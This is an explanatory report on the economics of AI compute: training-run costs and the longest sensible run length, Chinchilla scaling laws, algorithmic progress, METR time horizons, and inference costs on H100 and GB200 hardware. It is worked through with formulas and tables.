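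These conditions are favourable, because Nvidia ran the tests on at most 1,024 chips and large runs are less efficient. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports 54% utilisation with 16-bit numbers for Llama 3 405B on about 2,300 H100s, while Meta achieved 41% in its actual run on 16,000. A similar loss would add about a third to each cost in the table. Mixture-of-experts models use even less of a chip's peak rate, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. The GB200 achieves 1,292 trillion FLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3, about 26% of its peak, so each operation costs about 1.6 times as much as it does for Llama. Such models can still be cheaper to train, because they need far fewer operations per token.

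Early buyers of a new chip generation also save less than later ones. In an earlier round of MLPerf Training, NVIDIA measured the GB200 at 2.2 times the speed of Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B. At the 2026 prices, that speedup would save 28% of the cost of training. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that no one had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper links inside the racks kept failing.

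Developers have spent the savings, and much more, on larger runs. The H100 and GB200 came out two years apart, and training compute that grows fivefold a year makes runs 25 times as large in that time. A run of that size, 1.25×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, would cost $4.9 billion on H100s and $3.0 billion on GB200s, and even the lower figure is 15 times the $198 million for the original run. The cost trend of 3.5 times a year implies a rise of about 12 times in two years. Number formats could easily explain the difference. If the original run had used 16-bit numbers at 54% utilisation, it would have cost about $304 million, and the rise would be tenfold.

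*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) examines whether a profit-seeking company should respond to cheaper compute in this way. The paper assumes a company with no competitors that chooses how large a language model to train and how much data to use. Better models attract more customers but cost more to train and run. When compute is the limit, cheaper compute raises the most profitable training budget, because the company gains by scaling up both the model and its data. In the paper's baseline case, that budget grows roughly in proportion to compute per dollar, so a gain of 49% a year would justify about 49% more spending a year, far less than the actual increase.

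Hao and Merrill can explain current spending as profit-maximizing only if they assume that each improvement in quality brings in almost as much new demand as the last. If data is the limit instead, cheaper compute lowers the most profitable budget, since the company has nothing more to train on. Their model leaves out competition, which could push spending above the level that maximizes a monopolist's profit.

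### Why a run has a longest sensible length

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer, but a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the run length that best balances these effects.

Suppose a run must end on a fixed date, and the training that a developer can buy per month improves exponentially at a rate *g*. A run of length *L* starts *L* years before the deadline, when chips and methods were worse by a factor of e<sup>−gL</sup>. Its total yield is therefore proportional to

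L × e<sup>−gL</sup>

The derivative with respect to *L* is e<sup>−gL</sup>(1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. A run shorter than this would gain from starting earlier, because the extra time outweighs the loss in quality, while a longer run would gain from starting later.

The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and the rates for separate sources of improvement can be added together. Using their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues got very different limits depending on what improves while the developer waits.

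| What improves | *g* per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, it may as well start now and buy more chips as new money arrives. Methods are harder to change during a run, because the developer fixes most of the training recipe at the start. In a case added in May 2026, where chips and methods improve, budgets grow, and the developer adds chips during the run, the limit on the run's length is 10.2 months.

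Epoch AI later updated the rates. It assumed that chip price-performance improves 1.35 times a year and methods 3 times, and left out budgets because developers can now add chips during a run. This gives

g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

so the limit is 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of the uncertainty comes from methods. If they improve twofold a year the limit is about 12 months, and if they improve sixfold it is under 6. Using the newer figure of 1.49 for chips only shortens it to 8 months.

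Yield also changes little near the optimal run length. At these rates, a run of 6 or 12 months achieves 94% of the maximum yield, and a 3-month run achieves 67%. A developer therefore loses little by stopping well before the limit, and releases its product months earlier.

### Objections to the model

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentoring programme run by Epoch AI and a Harvard student group, tested the theory on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months. That is within all the theory's limits except the strictest, 5.4 months, which the study calculated using a newer estimate of progress in methods. But developers didn't appear to make the trade-off the theory describes. The average run used a GPU design about 2.5 years old, and longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones.

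The study also questions two of the assumptions. New chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually brings no better hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, but the theory counts their full price as a cost of a single model. A member of Epoch AI agreed in a reply that developers mostly weigh the model's continuing improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still defended about a year as a rough upper limit while chips and methods keep improving this fast.

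### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI estimated from the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length that frontier runs will reach the limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and everything else continued as before, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past compute growth to longer runs, but that share is for the wider group of models since 2018. For the largest language models since 2020, the growth rates imply about a fifth.

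To keep up a fivefold pace, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by about 3.2 each year instead of 2.3. They could build large clusters faster, though power and construction times limit this, or spread a run over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI have already used several sites to train Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

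One way to split a run is to keep a full copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different examples. The sites then combine their corrections to the parameters, so that every copy starts the next step with the same values. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is about 2 terabytes. Sites that exchange this much data after every step need very fast connections, or their chips will sit idle.

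Colossus 2, the largest single site, could handle a much larger training run than any known so far. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 1.3×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 8.6 months, roughly 27 times the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would take about two years to reach that size. But a developer that gave the whole site to one run for 8.6 months would have to do its experiments and serve its customers elsewhere.

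### Most research compute goes to experiments

Developers use far more compute for research than for the runs that produce their released models. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total research spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's figures are for 2024. The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published before listing on the stock market, and cover periods between mid-2024 and September 2025.

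| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars, assuming a utilisation of 15–35% for most of the training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A given run costs nearly five times as much under the most expensive combination of these assumptions as under the cheapest. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute went to one video model whose size is especially uncertain, and without its video models the company's share falls to about 12%. Because the shares measure spending, they probably understate how much of the computation final runs account for, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

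Experiments lower the risk of wasting money on a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a company wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long and costly run. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

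The price of a final run therefore greatly understates the cost of developing a model. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, the $121 million run on GB200s would be part of nearly $1.3 billion in research compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about 5% of the company's compute. A developer with that split could make its final runs several times larger without buying chips, by taking capacity from experiments or customers.

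## How training compute turns into model capability

Extra training compute lowers a language model's error by a fairly predictable amount, but the resulting gain in what the model can do is harder to predict. It is also difficult to isolate what compute contributes, because developers put compute into newer methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while also improving their training methods and data.

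### The scaling law of 2022

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. The model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%.

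A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

loss = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the model and its data grow.

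Size and data also determine the cost of the run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict each token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by giving it less data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering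 many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The published constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
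| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla. At that ratio, a pre-training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that calculation doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers train smaller models on many more tokens because they are cheaper to run.

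### What ten times the compute does to the error

If a developer splits the budget in the best way, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute. The exponent is αβ ÷ (α + β), or 0.178 with the corrected constants:

10<sup>−0.178</sup> ≈ 0.66

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, or by 30% with the original constants.

Extra compute lowers the total loss by a much smaller percentage than the reducible part. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the reducible part to 0.104 and the total to 1.921, a fall of 2.7%. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%.

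Each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute with the corrected constants and 88 times with the original ones. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an increase of that size takes 2.4 to 2.8 years.

### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

The size of a change in loss is a weak guide to its practical effect. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla a loss only 1.3% lower, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

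Small differences in error rate have large effects on tasks with many steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a task has *n* steps, the AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. The longest task that the AI completes at least half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles that length.

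The table starts from an error rate of 1% per step and assumes that this rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss.

| Training compute | Error per step | Success, 10 steps | Success, 100 steps | Success, 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 10× | 0.66% | 94% | 51% | 0.13% | 104 steps |
| 100× | 0.44% | 96% | 64% | 1.2% | 157 steps |
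| 1,000× | 0.29% | 97% | 75% | 5.4% | 237 steps |

The same tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points to the score on 100-step tasks and almost nothing on 1,000-step tasks. Benchmark scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, staying near zero at first, then climbing quickly and leveling off near 100%. A steady fall in the underlying error can produce a sudden jump in the score on one test.

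Real tasks are more complicated because an AI agent can notice and fix a mistake, and a single hard step may matter more than a hundred easy ones. It is also only an assumption that errors in doing work are proportional to errors in predicting text.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model on particular kinds of task. The model attempts each problem many times. A program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring approaches more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check many of the answers. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts.

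Reinforcement learning also made it possible to use more compute at run time. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and can try an approach, find an error and start again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The extra reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

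No formula for reinforcement learning in language models is as well established as the one for pre-training. The clearest results come from board games such as Hex and Connect Four, where each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Part of the recent fast pace of progress from reinforcement learning may be temporary, because compute for a method that starts with a small share of a developer's total can grow faster than the total only until that share becomes large.

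Researchers know more about run-time compute, because they can give a finished model a larger budget and measure the difference. In the simplest method, the model makes *k* attempts and a checker picks out a correct one if there is any. Fogelson and colleagues report that the success rate often fits

log(success rate) ≈ a × k<sup>b</sup>

where *a* and *b* are negative. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems in one attempt and *b* is −0.5. It would solve 60% with ten attempts, 85% with a hundred and 95% with a thousand. The first tenfold increase adds 40 points and the third only 10. Without a reliable checker the gain is smaller, because someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern in many tests: scores improve over a wide range of budgets and then flatten.

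### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress because strong models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks with a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, assuming an S-shaped relation between ability and score. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as overlapping results from other models connect those benchmarks.

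Epoch AI estimates that scores for models without reasoning rose only 6 points a year, while the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If training compute grew fivefold a year in both cases, each tenfold increase came with about 20 points for reasoning models and 9 for the others. Growth in training compute alone can't explain that difference. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious explanations, but the comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because developers have also given reasoning models their best data and most of their attention.

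Index points have no natural unit, so a gain of 14 doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

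Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, a developer can match a model trained with the old methods on three times as many chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, which is three in this example.

Estimates of the gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2 to 6 times a year, which would compound to between 32 and almost 7,800 times over five years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

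That figure describes the total stock of computing power. The physical compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year, so algorithmic gains of 2 to 6 times a year would multiply their effective compute by 10 to 30 each year. Physical compute would account for 70% of that growth at the low end and 47% at the high end, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Such a division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. To trace the source of that gain, they removed newer techniques from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most techniques improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the techniques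 together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives early Transformers an advantage of 352 times. Hoffmann and colleagues' better split of compute between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and the better compute split, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

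Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and extending the measured trend so far magnifies any small error in it. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains from compute and new methods can't be separated, because the methods help more at larger budgets. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a tiny training run by today's standards, all the new methods together may help only as much as using about 20 times the compute. At 2023 budgets, they help as much as using more than 3,000 times the compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models,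 the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

Compute also helps researchers find new methods. A technique that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a company with little compute could miss it. AI systems now do some of the research, which uses more compute. In an October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's research work probably caused most of the acceleration.

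### Evidence that compute causes the improvement

Compute budgets, data and staff have grown since 2012 while methods have improved, so a chart of released models can't show which of these made the models better. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of compute. In one set of runs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of the same basic design at nine compute budgets, from 6×10<sup>18</sup> to 3×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and tried several model sizes at each. The lowest loss fell as the budget rose, although the design and the source of the data stayed the same. The LSTM experiments are equally strong evidence, because a design that predates the Transformer also improved with more compute.

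These experiments show that compute lowers the loss, but they cover only a small part of the range that matters today. Grok 4's training run used about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, and no one outside the leading companies has varied compute at that scale while holding everything else fixed. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. The 530-billion-parameter model MT-NLG used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla, assuming six operations per parameter per token, but Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

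### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses capability as the length of a task. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

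A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

The first four estimates below come from METR (2026) and the fifth from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

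| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). The choice of tasks affects these estimates. Before METR revised its test set, the same method gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

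METR's tests have too few long tasks to measure the latest models reliably. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued fast progress. The best recent estimate is thus a doubling time of three to four months, but it rests mainly on models from before mid-2026.

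Pre-training alone can't explain why time horizons have grown so fast. In the simple model of tasks with many steps, a fivefold increase in compute lengthens the tasks an AI can complete by only a third, and a fifteenfold increase in effective compute by about 60%. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and a growing ability to recover from mistakes probably account for much of the rest. Forecasts that tie time horizon directly to compute therefore rely more on a past correlation than on a known mechanism.

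Critics doubt that the measure reflects ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Data from OpenAI support part of this criticism. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be only a few hours, well below METR's figures for models released months earlier.

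The same data still show rapid improvement. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. Progress looks slower when the agents are held to a higher success rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

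### Whether small developers appear to catch up

Measuring capability by success rate or by task length also affects comparisons between rich and poor developers. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose compute spending grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. The second developer still improves, because chips and methods get better for everyone.

They prove that if a measure has an upper limit, as success rates do at 100%, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing. If a measure has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length grows much faster than that, so the gap in task length persists.

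Both results appear in an example where methods improve threefold a year for everyone, a developer on a fixed budget can buy 49% more compute each year, and the frontier developer's compute grows fivefold. Both developers start with an error rate of 1% per step, which again falls in proportion to the reducible loss.

| | Success on a 100-step task: frontier | Success on a 100-step task: fixed budget | Length at 50% success: frontier | Length at 50% success: fixed budget |
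|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| After 5 years | 91% | 77% | 775 steps | 263 steps |
| After 10 years | 99% | 93% | 8,700 steps | 1,000 steps |

Over the ten years, the gap in success rates widens to about 15 percentage points and then narrows to 6, while the frontier developer's lead in task length grows from nothing to almost ninefold. Both results follow from the same error rates.

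The right measure depends on what the user needs. A programmer who checks an agent's code every few hours cares about the success rate on tasks of that length and will eventually have little reason to pay for the most expensive model, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep gaining from larger models. In chess, engines continue to improve with more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger engine makes no difference to someone who only wants to defeat a human.

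If a dangerous ability requires only a fixed level of skill, export controls on chips delay a country's access to it but don't prevent it. If the advantage keeps growing with capability, the controls can preserve a lasting lead. Fogelson and colleagues assume that improvements in methods spread to everyone. If companies kept their best methods secret, smaller developers would catch up more slowly, but they would keep catching up as long as some progress reached them.

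## How a chip generation changes the cost of running a model

New chips have cut the cost of running large models by more than you would expect from their peak computing rates. Nvidia's Blackwell generation also improved the memory and the links between chips, and inference depends heavily on both. How much a user saves varies greatly with the length of the prompt and the speed of the answer.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

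A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. It stores each token's keys and values, which are numbers used to process later tokens, in the KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the user's whole cache from memory.

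Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long each stage takes with a simple rule:

time = the longer of (operations ÷ computing rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule uses the longer of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can load the data for its next calculation while it performs the current one. In prefill, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes longer than loading data. In decode, it reads the same parameters to produce only one token for each user, so loading takes longer and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

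### Why sharing a chip lowers the cost

Providers group requests into batches during decode because giving every user separate chips would be very expensive. At each step, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce one token for every user in the batch.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a single chip runs a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and prompts are short enough to ignore the caches:

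time per step = the longer of p × N ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the computing rate. The time to read the parameters doesn't depend on the number of users, so extra users cost nothing until arithmetic takes just as long. That happens when

b = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 70 gigabytes. One H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds to read that much data, so a user gets at most 48 tokens per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Erdil assumes, a lone user's tokens would cost $11.60 per million. The formula gives a break-even batch of 295 users. If that many share the chip, the cost falls to 4 cents per million tokens and each user still gets 48 tokens per second. Any more users would slow everyone down without lowering the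 cost.

The break-even batch has grown because computing rates have risen faster than memory bandwidth. It is about 156 users for an A100 with 16-bit numbers, 313 for a GB200 with 4-bit numbers and 456 for a Rubin GPU with 4-bit numbers. A company with little traffic therefore gets less out of a new chip than a large provider does.

### Kimi K2.6 on a Blackwell rack

Epoch AI made a fuller calculation for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Epoch AI assumed the model runs on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

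In 4-bit form the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's combined bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, so it can read them all in 0.87 milliseconds. Each user's cache is about 280 megabytes. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the work adds up as follows:

| Work | Time | Limited by |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters 1,000 times | 868 ms for the whole batch | Bandwidth |
| Reading one user's cache 1,000 times | 0.5 ms per user | Bandwidth |
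| Processing one user's prompt | 1 ms per user | Arithmetic |
| Computing one user's answer | 0.5 ms per user | Arithmetic |

Epoch AI also gives 0.3 milliseconds for the last item but uses 0.5 in its totals. Reading the parameters once for prefill adds about another millisecond.

A technique called chunked prefill lets the rack do both kinds of work at once. While memory is busy with the answers of one batch, the arithmetic units start on the prompts of the next. The time for a batch of *b* users is then the longer of total arithmetic and total data movement:

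time in milliseconds = the longer of 1.5b and 869 + 0.5b

The two are equal at about 870 users. The table shows the resulting output and cost at $1.86 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate of an owner's cost. The whole rack costs $134 an hour at that price.

| Users in the batch | Output of the rack (tokens/s) | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | $0.34 |
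| 300 | 294,000 | 980 | $0.13 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 | $0.06 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 | $0.06 |

Real systems are slower than the formula predicts because it assumes full utilisation and leaves out the delays when chips exchange data. Epoch AI's more detailed version, which also covers speculative decoding, gives a theoretical output of 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another. To correct for these losses, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak computing rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This correction lowers the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

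The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because even the largest measured run used far fewer chips than a full rack. A separate benchmark suggests the figure is about right. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists 486,141 tokens per second for 72 GB200 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model about two-thirds the size of Kimi.

### From tokens to dollars

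At 400,000 tokens per second, the rack produces 1.44 billion output tokens an hour. At $134 an hour, that works out to about 9 cents per million output tokens. This includes the cost of reading eight prompt tokens for every output token, and that reading takes two-thirds of the computation. Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens, over 40 times as much. Part of the gap is probably because chips sit idle when demand is low and some requests are harder to serve than the one in the example.

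The same method works for an older server with eight H100s. The H100 can store 4-bit parameters but has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the server has to calculate with 8-bit numbers.

| | 8 H100s | 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the parameters once | 18.7 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Arithmetic per request | 52 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit | ~450 | ~870 |
| Theoretical output per chip (tokens/s) | 2,400 | 9,300 |
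| Output per chip after losses of 40% (tokens/s) | 1,430 | 5,560 |
| Owner's cost per chip-hour | $1.17 | $1.86 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $0.23 | $0.09 |

Each GB200 produces 3.9 times as many tokens per hour as an H100 and costs 1.6 times as much per hour, so a dollar buys about 2.4 times as many tokens. Renters may see none of this gain. GMI Cloud lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour and the GB200 at $8.00. At those prices, a million tokens would cost 39 cents on the H100 and 40 cents on the GB200.

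The calculation makes the H100 look better than it is. A batch of 450 would fill nearly all the memory that the parameters leave free. If the server reaches only 30% of its peak bandwidth and loses 5 milliseconds per step, each step takes at least 67 milliseconds. Users then get no more than 15 tokens per second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum they will accept. To reach 35, the server needs speculative decoding or a batch so small that many of the model's experts go unused. The GB200 rack can complete a step in about 8 milliseconds, which allows up to 127 tokens per second.

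### The effect of longer prompts

Programming agents often work with much longer prompts than the one in the example. Epoch AI repeated its estimate for longer prompts and extended it to all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The cost column assumes that owning these chips costs about $7 million an hour in total.

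| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output of all the chips (tokens/s) | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | $0.10 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | $0.32 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | $3.90 |

Output falls by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last, mainly because the chips process 16 times as much prompt for the same answer. The cost per token processed, prompt included, rises only from 1.1 to 3 cents per million. It rises because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. When the prompt grows to 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of 130 users instead of 870.

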